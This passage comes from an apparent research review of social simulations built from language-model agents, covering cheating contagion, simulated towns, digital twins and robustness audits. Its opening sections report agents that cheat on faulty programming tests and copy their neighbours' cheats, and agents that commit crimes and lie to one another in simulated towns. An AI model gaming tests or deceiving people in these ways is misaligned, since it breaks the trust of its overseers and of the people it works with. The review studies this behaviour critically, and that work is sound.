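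Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the others did so 2 per cent of the time. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single problem.

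The first 14 experiments used one OpenAI model. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude may behave differently on other tasks or in other versions, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

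Vaid predicted the contagion from research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The agents behaved as predicted. This adds no evidence about people, but the behaviour in question is that of language-model agents, which the experiments tested directly. It remains uncertain whether agents would behave the same way outside programming tasks with a deliberately faulty test.

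### Five towns with the same laws

Vaid's agents did one short task at a time, whereas Akkil and colleagues let the agents in Emergence World live together for 15 days. They set up five towns of ten agents each and gave every town the same personas, laws and starting resources. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of the four. Theft, violence and arson were illegal, but the agents had tools for committing all three.

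The table uses the crime totals that IFLScience quotes from the research team. The team identified the confirmed deceptions by checking suspicious messages against the town's records.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

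Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town, but this total is uncertain because they credit Flora with 28 arsons in one part of the paper and 56 in another.

Each row describes a single run, so comparing two models means comparing one town with another. Akkil and colleagues ran every set-up "several times" and report that the broad pattern stayed the same, but they do not give the number of runs or the results of the other runs. The ten agents in a town are also not independent trials, because one attack can lead to a series of retaliations.

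Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about which model is better, but Fortune called Claude "the safest" in the headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*.

Even if the pattern held over many runs, a low crime count could mean different things. Euronews (2026) reports that the GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive. They broke few laws, but they also cast no votes. The Claude town had no crimes and passed many laws, yet it had the most confirmed deceptions. In most of these, agents falsely told their neighbours that they had run out of credits. The deception count is inflated, because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times.

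The crimes also depend on the prompt. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it reaches zero. They also need influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, but also describes violence as criminal. The persona of the "conflict mediator", Anchor, recommends physical confrontation. A model's crime count partly reflects how it handles these conflicting instructions, so the same model might behave quite differently under another prompt.

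According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok town does not fit this explanation well, because two of its agents, Blackbox and Anchor, started fighting within hours, and half the town had broken the law by the end of the first day.

Akkil and colleagues conclude more broadly from the mixed town that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Their main example is Kade, an agent that ran on Claude. It committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, but three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town, after Flora had burned down its home twice. The story is suggestive, but the counts are weak evidence, because if Kade had broken rules at the mixed town's rate in both towns, it would still have had about a one-in-four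 chance of committing no violations in the all-Claude town.

The change for Grok is much larger, from a violation rate of 4.6 per cent in its agents' own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. More peaceful neighbours may explain the difference, but Grok's agents also had different roles in the mixed town. Anchor and Flora, both involved in the early violence in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed one. Researchers would have to run many mixed towns and rotate the models among the personas to separate the influence of neighbours from that of roles and chance.

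## Comparing simulated people with real ones

Anyone who wants to use a society of language-model agents as evidence about people has to validate it, which means testing whether it matches the human behaviour it is meant to represent. Researchers can do this at three levels:

- **Individual answers.** Does a simulated person answer questions as the real person does?
- **Treatment effects.** If an experimenter shows some people a message and others nothing, does the simulation predict how much the message changes the average answer?
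- **Group outcomes.** When simulated people interact, does the group end up where real groups do?

A simulation can pass at one level, predicting what people do under current conditions, and fail at the next, predicting how they respond to a change. Suppose ten colleagues wear ties every day, and a simulation assumes that everyone wears what they wore the day before. Its predictions are right for all ten people until the manager announces by email that ties are now optional. Three people stop wearing ties at once, but the simulation predicts that all ten will keep wearing them.

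A better simulation shows the email to each simulated employee separately and correctly predicts the three who stop wearing ties right away. The outcome still depends on the other seven, who will each stop only after seeing enough open collars. If one of them needs to see three, the next four, and so on up to nine, all seven eventually stop too. If the first needs to see four instead of three, nobody follows and seven ties remain, even though the email had the same immediate effect.

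A simulation can also get averages right and individuals wrong. If three of ten people stop and the simulation predicts that three others will, it has the correct number but is right about only four of the ten people.

### Individual answers

Park, whose team built Smallville, later tried to simulate particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. To create each person's agent, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their agents then took a personality test, played economic games and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-established survey of American attitudes and behaviour.

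The best-known result is that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did themselves. The calculation goes like this:

1. Participants answered 177 survey questions, and answered them again two weeks later. On average, 81.25 per cent of their second answers matched their first.
2. The agents' answers matched the participants' first answers 68.85 per cent of the time.
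3. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives 0.85.

The agents therefore got almost one answer in three wrong. Scaling their accuracy by people's own consistency makes sense, because no agent can predict an answer that a person gives more or less at random. But an agent can predict a person's answers better than the person repeats them. Someone who would say "agree" nine times out of ten matches their own earlier answer only 82 per cent of the time, while an agent that always says "agree" is right 90 per cent of the time.

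The 85 per cent also needs a baseline. A revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, provides one.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Agent that knows the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

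Always guessing the most common answer would score about 75 per cent on the scaled measure. An agent given the interview closes about half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency, and an agent given both the interview and the survey answers closes about two-thirds of it.

The economic games matter more for norms because they include the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, but the extra information did not help the agents predict how people would play. With every choice put on a scale from 0 to 1, the agents missed by 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 for a forecaster who always guessed the average choice. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.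 If so, an agent could describe someone's values well and still mispredict whether that person will cooperate.

Other researchers call a model of a specific person a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

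| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins who also answer higher. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each misses by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each still misses by one point, but their answers put the two people in the right order. So 500 answers could raise the correlation while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

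A correlation of 0.20 is weak, because twins with that correlation account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues tried other models and settings, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best combination reached 0.23. They say the much higher correlations in Park's original study are not comparable, because Park's team correlated answers across questions for each person. An agent can score well on that measure by giving answers that are common in general. To find out who is more likely to cooperate, a researcher has to compare people on the same question.

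On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins varied less than the people did. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. The correlation was lower for political questions and for questions with a more socially acceptable answer. This is a serious weakness for studying norms, which often depends on distinguishing what people do from what they know they are supposed to say.

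Better data can reduce some of these faults. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, agents given only demographic information agreed with a generic agent 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. For agents given the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 per cent. However, those agents answered questions from a standard survey, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins faced new studies, many with unfamiliar designs.

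Even when researchers need only the totals for a whole population, simulations give uneven results. In 2026 the Pew Research Center compared a January survey of American adults with digital twins that ran on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each model's average error was five percentage points or less. The lists differ between the two models, and researchers could not have known which answers to trust without the real survey.

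### Treatment effects

Many practical questions about norms concern change, such as whether people would waste less water if they learned how little their neighbours use. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. All the experiments used nationally representative American samples and were preregistered, meaning that the experimenters had fixed their plans in advance. The researchers gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary participants, the experimental text and the questions, and had it simulate the participants' responses. The predicted effect of a message is the average simulated answer with the message minus the average without it.

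GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, making them at least as accurate as human judges' forecasts. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments not yet published, whose results GPT-4 could not have recalled from its training data.

But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made roughly this kind of error in the study, published in *Nature* in July 2026. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The German newspaper taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that human forecasters exaggerated in the same way. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who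 expected twice the true effect would recruit about a quarter of the people needed.

Park and colleagues found even greater exaggeration in five experiments. Agents given demographic information overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and agents given interviews and survey answers by 4.9. This is partly because the usual measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by how much individuals vary. Simulated people vary too little, so the same difference between averages produces a larger effect size.

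The experiments that Hewitt and colleagues used also had people read a text and answer questions about it. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, and GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies of this kind, according to taz. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. The method worked less well on experiments about ethnicity, ethical dilemmas and social norms.

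Norms may be hard to predict partly because their effects are conditional. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. On Bicchieri's account, social norms depend heavily on interactions. Learning that colleagues disapprove of open collars may change the behaviour of an accountant who thinks most of them wear ties, but have no effect on one who thinks they don't.

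A model that matches people's ordinary answers may still predict treatment effects poorly, as the tie example suggests. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested this with 11 interventions and 59,508 people in 62 countries, and found that the two kinds of accuracy diverged. Training models on experiments may help more. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for studies outside the training data.

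### Group outcomes

In all of these tests, the simulated people answered alone. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) studied agents that respond to each other. They started with a simple GPT-4o agent that summarises what it has seen, assesses the situation and decides what to do. When this agent failed to behave like people in a published experiment, they added components, each a further question that the agent answers before it acts.

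The first experiment concerned third-party punishment, in which someone punishes a wrong done to somebody else:

1. One player has $10 and can share it with another, but keeps it all.
2. An observer can pay $2 to reduce the selfish player's winnings by $6.
3. A new player learns whether the observer punished, and decides how much money to send to the observer. The experimenter triples it.
4. The observer decides how much to send back.

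In the original human study, people sent more to observers who had punished, and those observers did return more. The simplest agents could not reproduce this because they all punished. Adding personas created some variation, but the new player still sent the same amount to punishers and non-punishers until Cross and colleagues added a "theory of mind" component, which has the agent consider what kind of person its partner is and how they might respond.

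| | People | Agents with both components |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% | 50% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45% | 41% |
| Returned by punishers | 45% | 55% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% |
| Standard deviation of amounts sent to punishers | 37 points | 13 points |

Cross and colleagues count an effect as reproduced if it is statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. The agents meet this standard, but they are much more like one another than people are, and the new player gives punishers only about half the advantage that people give them.

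The second experiment was a public goods game in groups of four, whose members changed every round. In one version, players could gossip by sending notes about a groupmate to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone from a round. In the human study, contributions were highest and rose over time when players could both gossip and exclude. They were lower with gossip alone and lowest with neither, and fell over time in both cases.

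Agents with personas and theory of mind reproduced three of these six patterns. They contributed more when gossip was possible, but the threat of exclusion did not raise contributions further, and contributions did not decline in the versions without exclusion. Cross and colleagues then tried two more components, each a question put to the agent. When asked how they felt, agents contributed more with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion, while people did the reverse. When asked for the best strategy to maximise long-term earnings, agents matched five of the six patterns, except that contributions with gossip alone stayed level instead of falling.

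The agents contributed less to a common pot after being told to think about their earnings, which is not very surprising. Cross and colleagues also chose this component after seeing where the earlier agents had failed, so the match is partly due to fitting. The same agents still reproduced the punishment experiment, which counts in their favour. A stronger test would be a prediction about people that nobody had checked before, and the study offers two.

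Two predictions from the simulation have not yet been tested on humans. The first is that people will punish less when nobody will know about it. In the simulation, 64.8 per cent of observers punished in public and 48.9 per cent in private. The second is that letting players talk before each round will raise contributions even when they can already gossip and exclude. In the simulation, talking raised contributions by about 7 per cent.

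Cross and colleagues take the punishment that remains in private as a sign that people have an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness. The punishment could also come from the language model, because every agent punished when it had no persona. Punishing therefore seems to be GPT-4o's default, which personas may only partly override. An experiment with people could test whether the figure of 49 per cent is about right, but even a correct figure would not show that people and agents punish for the same reasons.

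### How much validation is enough

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such simulations are a promising research method. Human studies are expensive, representative samples are hard to recruit, and some people never respond. Simulated participants could let researchers explore historical situations or try out large policy changes, and supply data for training AI systems. Anthis and colleagues consider the method ready for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They set out five challenges for wider use.

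| Challenge | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Simulated people are too alike | In a game where players pick a number from 11 to 20, models almost always pick 19 or 20, while people's choices vary widely around a median of 17 |
| Bias | The simulation is systematically wrong about particular groups | Simulated American pharmacists are mostly men, though 60% of real ones are women |
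| Sycophancy | The model produces answers that please the user | GPT-4 is more trusting than people are, and trusts more when told to |
| Alienness | Humanlike answers come from processes unlike human ones | Models match broad patterns in personality tests but not the answers to single items |
| Generalisation | Accuracy falls outside well-studied questions and populations | A simulation does well on a standard American survey but fails in a new setting |

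Some of these problems come from the training that makes a language model a good assistant. A developer may want a chief executive in a story to be a woman as often as a man, but about 90 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives are men, and a simulation of Fortune 500 chief executives should reflect that. A model trained to be friendly may also make simulated strangers too cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving models more detailed information about individuals, training them on data from social science, and asking them to predict behaviour as an expert would instead of playing a role.

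The results so far support part of this programme. Interviews and survey answers made Park and colleagues' agents more varied and less stereotyped. But they did not reduce the agents' tendency to maximise earnings in economic games more than people do, and even the best agents exaggerated treatment effects.

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the emphasis on individuals leaves out much of what produces social behaviour. Their main objections are that an agent that plays a role convincingly may still make decisions in the wrong way, and that a society is more than agents exchanging messages, because institutions and platforms determine what people see, what they can do and what happens to them. The same people may behave quite differently under another voting rule or stricter enforcement.

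Modellers often settle such matters without treating them as assumptions. To study the email about ties, a researcher might put it in every agent's prompt. In a real office, some people would not open it and others would hear about it at lunch. Li and Tao point out that this removes the difference between information that exists and information people know about. The order in which agents act, the number of agents and the network between them can also affect the results.

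Li and Tao therefore want researchers to specify a simulation's environment separately from its agents, including who sees what, who acts when and what each action leads to. Researchers would then change one part at a time and check whether the conclusions hold across different random draws and rewordings of the prompt. One worry is that so many fixed rules would make simulations as rigid as older models and leave the language model to supply only the dialogue. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into the prompts and the code, where they are harder to examine.

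Li and Tao overstate their disagreement with Anthis and colleagues by attributing to them the view that sufficiently humanlike agents would produce realistic societies by themselves. Anthis and colleagues define their simulations as substitutes for data from human research subjects, and they warn that a superficial match can hide the wrong mechanism. Much of their evidence comes from people who answered questions alone, while Li and Tao are concerned with what happens when people interact. The two groups disagree about where the main errors lie, and so about whether researchers should focus on improving the simulated people or the account of the world around them.

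Evidence from simulations of norms suggests that both the setting and the agents matter. In the Emperor's Dilemma, whether a few believers could start a cascade depended on who could see whom. The agents followed the same rules in every case, so a researcher who was wrong about who could see whom could not have corrected the error by improving the agents. But Cross and colleagues copied the rules of their public goods game from the laboratory, and had to change the agents to bring the results closer to human behaviour. Researchers can copy all the rules of a laboratory experiment, but they have to guess many of the rules when they simulate an office or a town.

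## Results that come from the design of the simulation

Suppose the language-model agents in a simulated office all start wearing ties. A norm may have emerged, or the ties could have come from the design of the simulation. The personas may include an instruction to look professional. The setup may resemble a well-known experiment on conformity, leading the model to reproduce the textbook result. Or the outcome may depend on a detail that nobody thought important, as other researchers found when they re-ran Axelrod's metanorms game.

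### An audit of 576 studies

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for these faults in simulations of collective behaviour published between December 2022 and May 2026. They found 350 papers containing 576 studies, and checked each study against six criteria whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each criterion. The last two columns cover studies of how agents respond to existing norms and studies of how norms, institutions and culture emerge.

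| Criterion | What a study has to do | All 576 | Existing norms (13) | Emerging norms (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different backgrounds, characters or roles | 85.4 | 90.9 | 76.0 |
| Interaction | Let agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6 | 75.0 | 88.9 |
| Memory | Let agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5 | 55.6 | 81.0 |
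| Minimal control | Avoid instructions that push agents towards the expected result | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Unawareness | Keep the purpose of the experiment hidden from the model | 37.7 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Realism | Compare the outcome with data on real people, not only with a theory | 36.1 | 8.3 | 24.0 |

Only 14 of the 576 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six criteria. The percentages leave out studies that reported too little detail to judge, which probably makes the field look better than it is. Studies of norms did slightly better than average at avoiding leading instructions and at hiding their purpose, but they rarely compared their results with data on people. Both groups are small, so one or two studies can change a percentage considerably. The larger group also includes attempts to predict elections.

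Zhou and colleagues tested whether six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could tell what each study's experiment was about from its instructions. On average, the models were correct in 65.2 per cent of cases, and they recognised games with explicit payoffs most easily. The models also judged whether the instructions steered agents towards the result the study's researchers wanted. On average, they judged that 50.6 per cent of the instructions did.

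The figure for steering is rough. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 72 per cent of the instructions and Gemini 3.7 Flash to only 27 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often objected to personality traits that the human judges accepted as a normal part of a persona, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

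Zhou and colleagues also argue that the recognition problem grows as models improve, because older models recognised only 50.8 per cent of experiments in a pilot review. But the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers, so the difference in recognition could come from the papers as well as the models.

### Five experiments repeated

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published experiments with the suspected faults removed.

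| Experiment | Original design | Changed design | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Told agents to show confirmation bias | Left that instruction out | Agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Told agents who liked whom | Agents had to find out by talking | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
| Telephone game | Told agents to pass a message on as accurately as possible | Left out the request for accuracy | The message's meaning drifted faster |
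| Following the crowd | Listed other agents' answers to a question | Agents discussed the question | Fewer agents switched to the group's answer |
| Making friends | Listed how many friends each agent had | Newcomers chatted with everyone first | No clear change: a few agents still had far more friends than most |

The fake news experiment gives the clearest evidence, because its two versions differed by a single instruction. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while agents without it more often asked for independent verification. Rewording the rest of the prompt reduced the gap between the two versions from 23 to 16 percentage points.

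The friends-and-enemies experiment is harder to interpret. It tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. In the original version, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is good evidence that they recognised the experiment. But the new version also stopped telling agents who liked whom, which they need to know to balance their relationships. It also used a sentiment-analysis program to turn their written opinions into likes and dislikes, and the program can misclassify them. However, some agents noticed that two of their friends were enemies and chose to stay friends with both.

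The criteria can be debatable. In the telephone game, for example, players usually try to pass the message on correctly, so asking agents to be accurate may simply describe the game.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under stricter conditions, but in their results most effects weakened, and the friendship pattern survived. They chose the five experiments partly because each broke at least one criterion, so their results can't be used to estimate how many of the other studies would change. Several of the re-runs used older models, such as GPT-3.5.

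### One persona in three formats

A prompt can determine the result even if it contains no leading instructions. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran 30 games with each format.

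When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. The same change made a difference of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. The choice between a paragraph and a bullet list would therefore have determined whether a researcher reported that GPT-5.2 agents sustain cooperation.

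Agents with the table were the least cooperative against programs that followed a fixed strategy. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Defecting against this program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so in practically every round the agents with the table must have defected and the agents with the paragraph must have cooperated.

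A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullet list. The gap for DeepSeek is 7.7 points instead of 1, perhaps because this figure is the largest difference between any two of the three formats.

The follow-up also compares games between two language models with games against fixed programs. Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs, but by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, probably because each agent reacts to the other's defections. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude and Gemini, but reduced it in DeepSeek. A developer therefore cannot test one agent alone and assume that a group will be equally sensitive to such a change.

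Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the moves as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", or in terms of risk, shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds shifted it by up to 6 points.

One of the experiment's own design choices was to treat a bullet list and a paragraph as having the same content, which is a matter of judgement. The program also counted an answer as defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would make agents look less cooperative.

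Both papers also simulate a social network of 100 agents who discuss AI regulation, where the formatting effect was easier to miss. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5.2's bullet-point personas as prose, agents chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7 per cent of the time. But they chose the same target only 55.1 per cent of the time, and interacted more with agents who disagreed with them.

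The two papers report conflicting results on which other settings matter in this network. The May paper found that showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the clustering of like-minded agents, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. The October follow-up found the reverse. It used a different statistical analysis and may have compared different settings, but the conflict suggests that one audit may not be enough to show which details are safe to ignore.

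### How much checking a claim needs

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a scheme for deciding what to test. It separates changes to how a simulation is presented, such as the order of the instructions or the agents' names, from changes to the simulated system itself. The second kind includes the choice of model, the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and the network. Researchers cannot test everything, so how much evidence they need depends on the claim. The table applies the scheme's three levels to the office.

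| Type of claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A dress code could arise through imitation | The result does not depend on a single prompt, random draw or model |
| Mechanism | The dress code lasts because colleagues frown at open collars | The result also survives changes to the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the setting and the way the researcher measures it |
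| Policy | An email making ties optional will end the dress code | The strictest checks, because someone may act on the prediction |

Open-ended simulations need more checks than games with fixed payoffs, and so do simulations in areas such as public health, where mistakes are costly.

Researchers state the claim and what would count as preserving it, list the changes they will test, and fix the test plan before they look at the results. They then report the size of each effect and give one of four verdicts:

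- Robust: the claim survives the changes tested.
- Scope-limited: it holds only under certain social conditions, which the researchers should name.
- Implementation-sensitive: it depends on a detail that should not matter, such as bullet points.
- Inconclusive: the evidence does not settle the question.

In the simulated network, 46 per cent of interactions were between like-minded agents when the starting network was least divided by opinion, and about 54 per cent when it was somewhat more divided. Real networks also differ in how divided they are, so Ye and colleagues treat the claim that an echo chamber forms as one that holds only under certain conditions. They treat stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a result that depends on how the simulation is implemented.

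Whether a result counts as a product of the simulation's design depends on which details the researcher considers socially relevant. Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant to their claim about echo chambers, but real platforms choose how many posts to show people, and that choice could affect whom those people talk to.

Ye and colleagues agree that every empirical method is sensitive to such choices, but point out that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with them and simulations of this kind have not. Testing every combination of choices would take many games. Three persona formats, three descriptions of the game and four ways of presenting its history make 36 combinations, and 30 games for each combination in four models would come to 4,320 games. Ye and colleagues changed one feature at a time, which takes far fewer games but can miss details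 that matter only in combination.

A more serious limitation is that a result can be robust for the wrong reason. If every model's training data described the same experiment and the models reproduce its known outcome, the result will hold across new formats, new wordings and a change of model. Researchers therefore have to combine robustness tests with tests of whether the models recognise the experiment.

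### Does recognising an experiment change behaviour?

The 65.2 per cent figure shows that models can often name an experiment when asked but, as in the dispute over the naming game, it does not show that they use this knowledge while taking part. The audit also used a leading question, with instructions to identify the experimental design, consider whether it replicated a known social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study.

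In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the behaviour of language models directly. One of the experiments was based on Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people matched the length of a line after others had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group roughly a third of the time. Bose gave the models either this task or an equivalent one with invented strings of symbols. In half of the trials, the prompt also named the experiment. The table shows how often the models followed the group's wrong answer.

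| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Naming the experiment greatly changed one model's behaviour but had almost no effect on the other two. Gpt-oss often gave the correct answer before following the group.

No model conformed in the unnamed version with lines, even though it is a textbook experiment that a model might well recognise. A recognisable set-up was therefore not enough to produce the famous result, though Bose did not check whether the models had recognised it. The name may also have worked as an instruction, since a model told that it is in a conformity experiment could treat this as a request to conform. Bose suggests giving models the wrong name to separate these explanations.

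Bose ran other classic experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, and the effect of naming the experiment in the prompt varied. People tend to prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains and to gamble when it is described in terms of losses. The model showed this tendency strongly when the prompt named the experiment and hardly at all otherwise. But when it had to estimate an invented quantity, it stayed close to a number mentioned in the question whether or not the prompt named the experiment. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model never did. Researchers therefore can't apply a general correction for a model recognizing an experiment, and have to test each result separately.

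Cues weaker than a game's name can also affect behaviour. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added numerical payoffs to realistic stories based on two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Across 14 models, choices that matched the Nash equilibrium became 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices best for the group became 10.6 points less common. The models may have recognised a game theory problem, but the payoffs also added information about the consequences, so the test does not separate the two effects.

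Some researchers try to keep the model from recognising the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt never names the game or mentions prisons, and players choose between blue and yellow. This removes the obvious clues, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. The prompt also tells the model to maximise its payoff over 100 rounds, and that instruction can steer the model's choices even if it doesn't recognise the game.

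### Assumptions and leading instructions

Every simulation needs assumptions, including some about behaviour. Zhou and colleagues count an instruction as leading if the simulation would still run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. Schelling's segregation model would fail a mechanical application of this test, because without the rule that residents want some neighbours of their own group, the program would still run but nobody would have a reason to move.

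Schelling's rule is acceptable because he states it openly and because the residents end up far more segregated than it requires. An instruction to wear what colleagues wear is much closer to its result, since we would expect agents given that instruction to end up dressed alike.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar exception for assumptions that are part of the research question. Making most agents selfish would bias a general study of public goods games, but it is necessary in a study of how selfish people play them. The same reasoning could partly justify the original fake news simulation. People do show confirmation bias, so a researcher could assume it and study how far a false story then spreads, but could not also report the bias as a discovery about the agents.

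Assumptions about human behavior also need evidence from real people. If a researcher programs agents to frown at open collars, studies of real offices should show that employees do this, and roughly how often. Without that evidence, the results describe only the simulated office.

### The same faults in human experiments

In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that reveal what an experimenter expects. Zhou and colleagues cite a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which an effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. They also cite a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that game theory predicts. Those students may have recognised the theory, or people who choose to study economics may already have been different.

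Language models make the problem worse in one respect, because agents that run on the same model all have the same training, and adding more agents does not average out the effects of that training. With human participants, a researcher can usually recruit people who have never heard of an experiment, and those who have heard of it may react differently.

Models also make some checks easier. A researcher can give the same model the named and unnamed versions of an experiment without the first affecting the second, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical texts, which cannot describe experiments devised later. Those texts might also contain too little about modern life for the models to represent people today.

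These criticisms apply mainly to claims about people. Zhou and colleagues exclude studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves, because such a group need not resemble any human society. But steering and formatting still matter in tests of AI systems if the test prompts differ from those the systems will receive in use.

### Checking a single norm

Suppose a researcher claims that simulated office workers developed a norm of wearing ties. Another researcher could check the claim as follows:

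1. Write the claim down in a form that could fail. For example, by round 50 at least 80 per cent of agents wear ties and at least half of all open collars draw a frown. List the assumptions separately.
2. Read everything the model receives, including the personas, the list of possible actions and any questions it has to answer before acting. Remove each sentence that the program does not need, one at a time, and reverse it where possible. If the norm disappears, the sentence has to become a stated assumption, with evidence that it is true of people.
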